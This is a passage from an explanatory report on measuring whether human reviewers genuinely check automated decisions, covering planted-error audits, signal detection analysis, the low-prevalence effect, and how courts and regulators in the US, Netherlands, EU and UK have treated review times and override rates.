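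The county later discovered that many of the scores workers saw had been wrong, mainly because some database queries returned zero when they shouldn't have. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared those scores with the ones the workers should have seen. Running this as an experiment would be unethical because it would mean showing workers wrong scores for children who might be in danger.

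Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed the fault again in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The later paper covers 10,946 calls up to December 2017 in which the worker saw a score and was free to decide.

| | Flag on the screen | No flag on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score required a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score didn't require one | 41 | 8,056 |

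The flag was missing from more than two thirds of the calls that should have had it, but workers still investigated these calls about as often as the ones with a correct flag. Their decisions had changed when the software arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. They investigated 77% of calls that met the standard for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of other calls, down from 61%. Most of the calls with a missing flag still had a fairly high score on the screen, which probably helped workers recognize that they should investigate.

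The earlier paper, which uses a slightly different set of calls, reports that workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those with a wrong flag. They therefore overrode 34% of flags overall and 43% of the wrong ones. Workers who overrode flags at random could also have an overall rate of 34%, but the higher rate for wrong flags suggests that these workers did a little better than that.

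The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations appear justified, since more than half of the underestimated cases that workers sent for investigation led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

The difference between 57% and 66% may be chance, because with only 41 wrong flags, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. Fogliato and colleagues also found that workers investigated wrongly flagged calls more often than similar calls without a flag, although this result didn't meet their standard for statistical significance. The workers may have been deferring to the software, or they may have been reluctant to ask a supervisor for approval.

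The fault was also partly predictable from the details of the case, so families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk than even their correct scores suggested. A "correct" score is only the score the software was designed to produce. Workers were supposed to consider other things too, so overriding a correct flag wasn't necessarily a mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still hear the caller's account and look at the county's records, which often contained the information the software had missed. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. Workers hired later might do worse, and the study can't test that.

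An auditor of another system can look for a similar fault, such as a period when a data feed was broken. This works only if the office kept the outputs that reviewers saw and the data needed to calculate the correct ones. But the auditor can't choose the number or kind of errors, and many offices won't have had a suitable fault.

### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded case is a case with a known error that an auditor places in the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. In a benefits office, the auditor could proceed like this:

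1. Choose old claims on which two experienced caseworkers agree about the right outcome.
2. Change the names and dates, and attach a wrong recommendation. The file must contain the evidence that it is wrong, such as a bank statement showing a returned deposit.
3. Have someone outside the team add the claims to the ordinary queue, a few at a time.
4. Block these claims from the payment system and from the software that sends letters.
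5. Count how many of the wrong recommendations the reviewers override.
6. Check a sample of ordinary claims to find out how often the reviewers override recommendations that are right.

Suppose the reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors. The detection rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. Even at the upper end, they would miss two thirds of such errors. In the earlier example, deciding 500 agreements again gave an interval of 11% to 37%, so the planted errors give a slightly more precise estimate with a tenth as many cases. But they provide little information about individual reviewers. If five people each received ten planted errors, someone who missed all ten could still have a true detection rate of up to 26%.

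Old or invented claims are safer to test with than live ones. If the auditor attached a wrong recommendation to a live claim and the reviewer missed it, someone could lose their rent money. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code also used a seeded test, but it avoided this problem because the dangerous commands never ran. The experiment had 1,053 testers, so the confidence interval for its 13.6% detection rate is narrow, at about 12% to 16%.

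The result also depends on which errors the auditor plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A test with only four-point errors would have given the same experts a detection rate nearly twice as high as a test with only two-point errors.

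Missing information may be harder to notice than wrong information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something rather than inserting a mistake. People may not have the same weakness, but an auditor would be sensible to plant a few claims with a missing payslip alongside those with a wrong figure. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have done well. The sixth step above guards against this.

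The review log can help explain the misses. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts that each contained one wrong figure, and limited how many figures it could look up. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, so it missed errors only where it hadn't looked. The paper makes no direct claim about people, but an auditor can likewise compare the errors people missed with the records they opened. A caseworker who approved the refusal without opening the bank statement didn't check for the returned deposit, while one who opened it and still approved the refusal may not know that such deposits don't count as income.

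#### False weapons at airports

Airports have long used planted errors to test screeners, the security officers who look for weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists an approved set of these images.

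At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum to have more training and pass a test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the false threats on average.

Screeners can sometimes tell that an image is false, though. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images, and 34% of the images looked unrealistic in some way. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, and others were in implausible places, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. When the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% when it had added the weapon to a bag.

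The ratings don't show how often screeners used these signs to find the weapons. The researchers think the method is still useful because two thirds of the images looked realistic, but a screener who is good at spotting fakes could get a high score without being good at spotting real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 88%, even allowing for differences between the tests.

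Caseworkers could learn to recognise planted claims in the same way, for example if they all arrive on a Monday or contain a returned deposit of exactly £400. An auditor can check for this by asking a few caseworkers from another office to pick out the planted claims from a mixture of planted and real ones. If they do no better than chance, the planted claims are realistic enough.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

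Reviewers who catch only 20% of errors may be unable to recognise the rest, or they may have doubts but override only when nearly certain. An auditor can distinguish these two explanations using signal detection theory, a method from psychology.

The theory assumes that every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs cause more suspicion on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides an output when the suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for right ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output, the formulas are:

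d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Suppose the reviewers who caught 20% of the planted errors also overrode 1% of the correct recommendations. Since z(20%) is −0.84 and z(1%) is −2.33, d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 1.6.

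A d′ of 1.5 means that the reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones reasonably well. At zero, they would override both equally often. Because few errors were planted, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9. A criterion of zero would put the threshold midway between the averages for right and wrong outputs. The reviewers' criterion of 1.6 is much stricter, so they seldom intervene. The next table keeps d′ the same and varies the threshold for 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong.

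| False override rate | Detection rate | Errors corrected | Right outputs made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 40 | 98 |
| 5% | 44% | 87 | 490 |
| 23% (c = 0) | 77% | 154 | About 2,240 |

With these numbers, telling the reviewers to override more often would add far more errors than it removed, though managers who saw only the detection rate of 20% might do it. Letting reviewers send doubtful cases to a colleague would make more sense, because a false alarm would then take some time but wouldn't produce a wrong decision. If d′ were close to zero, a different threshold wouldn't help, and the reviewers would need training or better information.

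Sensitivity and criterion can also be calculated for three of the examples in earlier sections or above.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits reviewers in the example | 20% | 1% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Allegheny call workers, for flags | 43% | About 34% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Participants in the Zurich maths-test experiment | 60% | 64% | −0.1 | −0.3 |
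| Language model in *Beyond Accuracy* | 99% | 58% | 2.1 | −1.3 |

The benefits reviewers override far less often than the Zurich participants but are much better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. The Allegheny row should carry less weight, because there were so few incorrect flags and a worker could have good reasons to override a correct one.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

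People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and missed 30% when 1% of the images did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change consistently. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than the average in the published studies, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects.

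Caruso and colleagues also found a stronger effect when people learned after each image whether they had been right. People mostly learn from that feedback that there was nothing to find, which probably encourages them to expect nothing. Reviewers in an office rarely receive such feedback, so the effect may be weaker there. Nearly all of this research concerns searching images, which is a different task from reading a benefits file.

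*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there. If file reviewers behave similarly, software that rarely makes errors could shorten review times by making reviewers less thorough, as well as by leaving them less to correct.

This affects how many errors an auditor should plant. If an office handles 1,000 claims and the software is wrong in 1% of them, adding 50 planted errors raises the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to almost 6%. That may make the reviewers more alert, in which case the auditor will overestimate how many errors they normally catch. Spreading the same 50 errors over 10,000 claims raises the share only to 1.5%.

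In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of radiologists at a hospital's breast cancer screening service. They spread the X-rays over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later looked at the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the session, so a test in which errors are common can overstate how well reviewers catch them in normal work.

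Some organisations may want the planted errors to make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When they added 50 extra displays that all contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common.

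The benefit was mostly limited to the letter shown in the extra displays. An office that planted only returned deposits might train its caseworkers to find returned deposits and little else. Its test results would improve every month while the detection rate for other errors stayed the same. The auditor should vary the planted errors and occasionally include a new kind to see whether the improvement extends to it.

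### Blind second review

The random-sample check described earlier, which hides the software's output and the first decision, measures how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers normally see only the cases the software flags, the sample must also include cases it didn't flag.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* shows why in a simulation. When the software flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by also doing ordinary reviews of other cases. Even when the software flagged every detectable error, only 21 reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone.

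To hide the first decision from the second reviewer, the auditor should also remove any letter to the claimant, caseworker's note or payment record that reveals it. The second reviewer should see only the documents that were available when the first decision was made. Otherwise, a different decision may reflect new evidence rather than an error, as it can on appeal.

Second reviewers make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, those mistakes can badly distort the estimated detection rate. In the earlier example of an office with 10,000 cases, reviewers corrected 40 errors and second reviewers flagged eight more among 500 agreements, which gave a detection rate of about 20%. Suppose the second reviewers wrongly object to 1% of right decisions. About five of the eight would then be false alarms, leaving three real errors in 500, or about 60 in the whole office. The detection rate would be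 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. A third person should therefore look at every case in which the second decision differs from the first.

Experts often disagree even when they use the same written standard. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three social scientists judged the results of 280 runs of AI-assisted research without knowing which version of the process had produced each one. Their average agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two experts each rejected 10 out of 100 cases, a kappa of 0.67 would mean they both rejected seven of the same cases, and each rejected three that the other accepted.

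Blind review is also slow. At 20 minutes per case, 500 cases take 167 hours, whereas reviewers might get through 50 planted claims in a few hours of ordinary work. But planted claims only test whether reviewers catch errors that the auditor thought of. An office that has the time should do one blind review to find out which errors the software makes, and then plant similar ones.

Some organisations have a second person check every case as a permanent safeguard, not only as an audit. In breast cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each X-ray. Becker and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect, and warn that using one may cost too much in practice.

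### Recording the reviewer's own decision first

An ordinary review log doesn't show whether a caseworker who agrees with the software deferred to it. To find out, the office can hide the recommendation until the caseworker has read the file and entered a decision. The caseworker then sees the recommendation and can keep or change that decision, and the log records both the original and final decisions.

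Suppose the software is wrong in 20 of 200 cases. A caseworker's first decision is right in 12 of those 20, but the caseworker switches to the wrong answer in nine of the 12 after seeing the recommendation. The final detection rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. Another caseworker gets only three of the 20 right at first and keeps all three, for the same 15% rate. An auditor could not tell the two apart from an ordinary log. The second caseworker needs training, while the first already knows how to do the job and needs a reason to trust their own judgment.

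Rosbach and colleagues used a similar design in their experiment with pathologists. The experts in *EduPanel* also gave their own ratings and could revise them after seeing the AI system's. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI's rating was right and 21% when it contained a planted error. They usually kept their own rating in both cases, although they often recognised the errors. When an expert's rating differs from an erroneous AI rating, keeping it may be the right response, so a low revision rate here isn't a sign of inattention.

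Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation might also reduce automation bias, since they have to think about the case themselves. Fogliato and colleagues describe the results of such attempts as mixed. A caseworker in a hurry can enter a guess, wait for the recommendation and copy it. Reviewers who have committed to an answer may also defend it too stubbornly, which would reduce deference but increase false overrides.

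The method takes extra time because nobody can approve a case without forming a view of it. An office could use it for a random 5% of cases, but the caseworker would know which ones they were. The sample would then measure how well the caseworker can decide a claim and how easily the software changes their mind. The auditor still needs planted claims that look like all the others to find out whether the same person opens the bank statement during routine work.

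## How have courts treated these figures?

Judges usually have the number of decisions, the time they took, and a claimant's argument that nobody could have considered so many cases so quickly. They seldom have the results of a planted test or a blind second review. American courts have been reluctant to accept such arguments about government officials, but in the best-known Dutch case, the court expected the company to prove that its reviewers had done something.

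### Why American courts don't question officials

Under the presumption of regularity, American judges assume that public officials have done their duty unless there is strong evidence that they haven't. If an official signs an order stating that he considered the evidence, a court will normally accept that he did.

The U.S. Supreme Court was briefly stricter in a dispute over the rates charged at the Kansas City stockyards. The plaintiffs alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had set the rates without hearing or reading the evidence, and that all he knew about the case came from talking to his staff. In 1936, in the first of its four rulings in the dispute, the Court stated the principle that "the one who decides must hear". It also ordered the Secretary to answer the allegation, according to its second ruling, *Morgan v. United States*.

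A lower court then took the Secretary's testimony. When the case returned to the Supreme Court for the last time, in 1941, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, recounted this history in *National Nutritional Foods Association v. Food and Drug Administration* (1974) and described the 1941 decision as taking back most or all of what the Supreme Court had given in 1936. It also cited a commentator who pointed out in 1938 that, under the stricter rule, a Secretary would have to hear every case personally and would have time for little except matters that were petty from a national point of view.

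The Supreme Court allowed exceptions in a 1971 case about a highway. Judges may take officials' testimony if the agency gave no formal reasons for its decision, but if it did give reasons, the challenger must first make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". So these challengers need evidence of misconduct before they can get the testimony most likely to reveal it. They depend on leaks, former employees and whatever the agency publishes, which is often just the number of decisions and their dates.

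### Thirteen days and 20,000 letters

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent more than a decade on new rules for special dietary foods. The hearings lasted almost two years and produced over 32,000 pages of testimony. After the FDA published near-final rules in January 1973, it received 1,000 pages of formal objections and 20,000 letters. The commissioner, Charles Edwards, resigned before issuing the final version. His successor, Alexander Schmidt, took office on 12 July and signed the rules on 25 July. In them, he stated that he had considered the evidence and all the objections.

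A trade association and a company called Solgar asked the Second Circuit for permission to question Schmidt under oath. They accepted that a court couldn't probe an official's mental processes, but wanted to find out whether he had exercised any. They pointed out that he had also signed 14 final regulations, 13 proposed ones and six notices in the same 13 days.

Their suspicion is understandable. If Schmidt had worked eight hours on each of the 13 days and done nothing but read the letters, he would have had about 19 seconds for each one and no time for the 1,000 pages of objections or the testimony.

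Judge Henry Friendly agreed that the court had the power to take such evidence, but he refused to use that power. In his view, Schmidt could consider the summaries of the objections and the FDA's answers in the introductions to the rules, and discuss them with his staff, without reading all this material. Friendly thought Schmidt could have done that in the time, though he didn't envy him the task. Without very powerful evidence to the contrary, the court had to presume that Schmidt had done it. Otherwise, Friendly wrote, government would become impossible, because every new agency head would have to start again on whatever was waiting for a signature.

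Friendly's definition of the task made the 19 seconds irrelevant, but it also let Schmidt rely on summaries that staff presumably wrote. If the staff had left out or misdescribed a good objection, he would have been no more able to notice than a caseworker who reads only the summary page.

Friendly noted that the presumption was especially important for general rules, rather than decisions about individuals. Schmidt was finishing a project his predecessors had worked on for years, and nobody lost a benefit or a home because a letter went unread. The speed argument also failed in the next case, even though that case concerned a single person.

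### Fifty deportation appeals in a day

Marwan Albathani, a Lebanese Christian, asked for asylum in the United States. He said Hezbollah members had beaten him twice and threatened to kill him because he had belonged to a rival militia. An immigration judge didn't believe him, partly because his account kept changing, and Albathani appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals.

Three board members normally reviewed each appeal. Under a shortcut introduced in 1999, one member could uphold the judge's decision in a standard statement without giving reasons. The member first had to conclude that the result was correct, that any errors were harmless, and that the appeal raised nothing new or substantial. One member rejected Albathani's appeal this way on 9 April 2002.

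In *Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2003), Albathani appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. He and the immigrants' groups that supported him argued that a court could not tell from a one-line decision whether the board member had reviewed anything. They also pointed out that the same board member had decided over 50 cases on 31 October 2002, or about one every ten minutes over a nine-hour day.

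#### How good was the ten-minute figure?

The figure came from the Los Angeles Times article *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, whose reporters counted the decisions that the board member, Frederick Hess, signed that day. Fifty cases in nine hours works out to 10.8 minutes per case, assuming Hess took no breaks. A colleague also signed more than 50 decisions.

The Justice Department objected that the date on a decision was the day the board mailed it, not necessarily the day a member decided it. The objection is reasonable, since decisions mailed together on a Thursday could be a whole week's work. But board members privately told the reporters that some of them did decide as many as 50 cases a day.

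The ten-minute figure also leaves out earlier work by the board's lawyers, who assessed the evidence and proposed a decision for the member to approve. The cases ranged from simple questions of jurisdiction to complicated asylum claims, so Hess could have decided 40 simple cases in three minutes each and had 42 minutes for each of the other ten.

The biggest weakness in Albathani's argument was that Hess signed those 50 decisions more than six months after Albathani lost his appeal. They were some evidence of how the board worked in October, but not direct evidence of what happened to his file in April.

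#### The court's answer

The judges had read the record of Albathani's hearing themselves, and they accepted that nobody could review it in ten minutes. The First Circuit's *Errata Sheet* shows that they later replaced the sentence making this point, so they evidently took some care over its wording. They also agreed that board members had to review the record, even when the immigration judge had found the applicant not credible.

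The judges in Albathani's case still refused to infer "from these numbers alone" that board members weren't doing the required review. They noted that courts also dispose of some appeals in a single line to manage a heavy workload. Even if the board member had neglected Albathani's file, the error would have been harmless, because there were good grounds for rejecting his appeal.

The harmless-error argument makes it hard to win an individual case by proving that the review was too fast. The court will reverse the decision if the evidence for asylum is overwhelming and uphold it if the evidence is weak, however long the board member spent on the review.

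The court could overturn the finding against Albathani only if the evidence compelled the opposite conclusion. The board had more freedom and had sometimes rejected an immigration judge's view that an applicant was lying. A careful board member would therefore believe some applicants even though the evidence also allows a reasonable person not to. If the board member signs without reading the file, such an applicant loses the only review that could have helped, and the court will call the error harmless.

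#### What would have been enough?

The judges said that evidence of "systemic violation" of the board's own rules would have made it a different case. They didn't explain what would count as such evidence, but the newspaper article contains several possible examples.

The share of appeals that the board rejected rose from 59% in October 2001 to 86% in October 2002. During that period, summary rulings rose from 9% of the board's decisions in February 2002 to 38% in March. The higher rejection rate could mean that the board had stopped looking for errors, or that it was clearing a backlog of 56,000 cases by deciding the hopeless ones first, so it isn't conclusive either.

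There was also evidence of pressure on the board. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, planned to cut it from 23 members to 11 and said productivity would be one factor in deciding who stayed. Lory Rosenberg, who had just left the board after seven years, said its lawyers were rewarded for numbers, not for finding the one case a judge had got wrong. The groups supporting Albathani argued that members were hurrying to keep their jobs. The judges replied in a footnote that his appeal concerned only the 1999 rules.

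The most persuasive evidence was the file of Prakong Phunta Thanthima, a seamstress from Thailand whom an immigration judge had ordered deported because she missed a hearing. The immigration court had sent the notice to a sweatshop that had already closed, although the immigration service had her correct address. Hess rejected her appeal in two paragraphs, saying she should have given the immigration court her address too. He may have read the file and interpreted the rules harshly. But readers can examine the reasoning in a case like hers, and the court would have found a collection of similar cases much harder to dismiss than an average.

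### Insurance companies and other private reviewers

The presumption of regularity protects public officials, so an insurance company can't rely on it. Judge Friendly's main reason for the presumption was that government would become impossible if officials had to explain how they reached their decisions. That reason doesn't apply when a company's doctors have to explain how they reviewed a claim.

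In *Kisting-Leung*, the California lawsuit against Cigna, the court counted the 1.2-second figure in the patients' favour before anyone had proved it. The patients still have to prove their claims at trial, but without the presumption they have a better chance to collect the evidence.

The plaintiffs in *Lokken*, the case against UnitedHealth, won access to staff pay and performance records through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side has to hand over documents that the other needs. Unlike Schmidt's challengers, they didn't first have to show bad faith. The records could help show whether staff were free to disagree with the software, which bears on the plaintiffs' contract claim.

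A claimant who wants figures on a reviewer's caseload or refusals can make the same kind of argument. The reviewer's pay is relevant if the claimant says that bonuses depended on speed, and the refusal rate is relevant if the claimant says that the reviewer approved whatever the system recommended. The claimant will find it much harder to explain why the court needs either if the dispute is only about the meaning of one policy clause.

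### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Companies in Europe have a different reason to talk about their reviewers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits "solely" automated decisions, but those limits don't apply if a person made the decision, so a company benefits from showing that the person's review was real.

Uber used software to look for signs of fraud by its drivers. Several drivers lost income when the company deactivated their accounts, and they asked it for the personal data behind the decisions. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, so it mattered whether the deactivations were automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) notes that legal scholars disagree about whether this right covers all automated decisions or only solely automated ones.

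According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling in the dispute, two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company deactivated an account. On appeal, Uber said that one or more members of the Kraków-based team had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or asked for their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which its risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its final decision on the conversation.

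The last paragraph of that summary says the opposite, that people were meaningfully involved in every case, which seems to be a mistake. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record kept by an EU agency, supports the first version. It reports that the court rejected Uber's defence on the facts and didn't let the company use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

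In both Schmidt's rules and Uber's defence, an organisation offered a description of its own review as evidence. The FDA's statement that the commissioner had considered everything was enough for the Second Circuit, because the law presumed it was true. Uber's account of its risk team wasn't enough for the Dutch court, which expected the company to support it with evidence. Having two people agree didn't help Uber without evidence of what either had checked.

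The court doesn't seem to have considered how long the reviews took or how often the reviewers disagreed with the software. But the figures it found missing would have come close to an override rate. Suppose Uber had shown that its software temporarily blocked 1,000 drivers, that the risk team phoned 300 of them, and that it unblocked 120 after hearing their explanations. That would have been good evidence that the team could change the outcome and sometimes did. It wouldn't have shown that the other 880 decisions were right, but the court wasn't asking whether they were.

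In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court confirmed that Uber had failed to comply with the judgment. The drivers' union ADCU reported the penalty in its announcement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

Uber also faces a newer collective claim in the Netherlands, described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. A foundation argues that Uber's software breaks the same GDPR rule by setting drivers' pay for each trip and choosing who is offered it, without human involvement. If that is right, there are no review times to measure, and the court would only have to decide whether these decisions affect drivers seriously enough to fall under the rule and whether an exception applies.

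### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sends them to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It said it only provided information and its customers made the decisions.

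The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ challenged that in a German court. The judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that it could if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

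The court held that "decision" in the GDPR is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation. The decision also had to be automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. Finally, the score had to affect the person significantly. On this point the court relied on the German judges' finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" if the applicant's score is too low.

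This is the closest any of these courts came to deciding a case on an agreement rate. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal website, likewise points out that the score was a decision because of this factual finding. But the judgment doesn't give a percentage, so it doesn't establish whether 90% would be enough or 99% would be needed.

The finding also concerns only people with low scores, which makes it more useful than an overall rate. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. It refuses 98 of the 100 applicants whose scores are too low, and 200 of the other 900 for reasons such as an unstable income. The bank followed the score in 98 + 700 = 798 cases, an overall agreement rate of about 80%. It could claim that it often departs from the score, even though an applicant with a low score has only a 2% chance of a loan.

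The two usual explanations for high agreement, an accurate system and easy cases, wouldn't necessarily have helped SCHUFA, because the court was asking how much the score influenced the bank, not whether the score was right. If a bank refuses people because their scores are low, it draws strongly on the scores even if every refusal is sensible. That would not be true if the bank assessed each applicant independently and happened to reach the same result, but the German judges had also found that the score normally determined whether and how the business would deal with the person.

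The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scores, and the bank generally couldn't, because it lacked the information. Since the score itself is a decision, SCHUFA can calculate it only under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The German judges seriously doubted that German law met that condition. The CJEU also repeated that whoever controls the processing must be able to show that it follows the GDPR's basic principles.

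It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to an agency or insurer that runs its own software and employs its own reviewers. The gap arose because one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. When a single organisation does both, it has the information and can't pass responsibility to someone else. A court could still treat a recommendation that reviewers almost always follow as the real decision, but it could also ask what the reviewers did, as the Dutch court did in Uber's case eight months earlier.

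### Which evidence has persuaded judges?

The results depended heavily on who had to prove what.

| Case | Figure before the court | What had to be proved, and by whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Nutritional Foods (1974) | 13 days for a vast record | Bad faith, by the challengers | Commissioner didn't have to testify |
| Albathani (2003) | One appeal every ten minutes | Systemic violation of the rules, by the applicant | Deportation order stood |
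| Uber (2023) | None | More than symbolic review, by the company | Defence of human review failed |
| SCHUFA (2023) | Refusal in "almost all cases" after a low score | Strong influence on the bank, already found by the German judges | Score can be a decision |
| Kisting-Leung (2025) | 1.2 seconds per claim, as alleged | Nothing yet, because the judge assumed the allegations were true | Two of three claims continued |

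No claimant in the table has won a final judgment based on a review time. In *Kisting-Leung*, the review time only helped a claim proceed, alongside allegations about how PxDx worked. The high agreement in the SCHUFA case mattered because the German judges had connected it with how banks used the scores.

Testimony has been more powerful evidence than review times or override rates. In the foreclosure cases, Jeffrey Stephan's admission that he hadn't checked the figures in the documents he signed did far more damage than how many he signed.

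Albathani's statistic came from the wrong month, and three of the plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung* couldn't show that PxDx had processed their claims at all. A record of who opened the claimant's file, what they looked at and when they decided would have solved both problems. The organisation normally holds that record, and under the American rule for public officials, a challenger may never get to see it.

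## What do regulators ask for, and can the figures be gamed?

The main rules on automated decisions in Britain, the EU and California set no minimum review time or required override rate. They describe what a reviewer must do, and the organisation must show that its staff do it. This avoids penalising accurate software, but it also lets organisations choose their own figures, and staff can learn to produce whatever figures their managers want.

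### Routine agreement and the missing proof

In 2019, the ICO published a series of blog posts about how it planned to audit AI. At the time, the GDPR's strict conditions covered only decisions that software made alone. In one of the posts, *Automated Decision Making*, Binns and Gallo warned that an organisation couldn't escape those conditions by having a person rubber-stamp the software's decisions.

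According to Data Protection Report, a legal blog, the post advises organisations to monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The law may treat those reviewers' decisions as solely automated.

Routine agreement alone doesn't meet that description. This matters when the software is very accurate, because a careful reviewer might agree with it 99.5% of the time. If routine agreement were enough, this reviewer would count as a rubber stamp and could avoid the label only by overriding correct outputs. Under the ICO's wording, the reviewer can instead produce notes on what they checked or good results on seeded cases, which a colleague who agreed just as often without opening the files couldn't do.

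The wording gives much less protection to a careful reviewer whose office keeps no records. Only the organisation can create those records, and it benefits if the review counts as real, which helps justify a result that may seem unfair to the reviewer. Uber's defence in Amsterdam failed for a similar reason.

To make genuine assessment more likely, the post also said that reviewers should know how often the system could be wrong and that managers shouldn't penalise them for overriding it. Reviewers should also have information that the system doesn't use, such as a face-to-face interview with a job applicant. The participants in the Zurich maths-test experiment had no such information, and their changes made the estimates slightly worse. Data Protection Report doubts that every system can pass. If nobody can work out how a complex model reached its output, a reviewer may have no way to assess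 it, however much time they have.

### Britain's 2025 test

Parliament has since written the idea into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under a definition that took effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The Act also allows most significant decisions of this kind, most of which Britain used to prohibit, if the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and provides human intervention if they ask. These particular safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved from the start, so organisations still have a reason to describe their reviews as better than they are.

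The ICO published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the chapter that deals with human involvement, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
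- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

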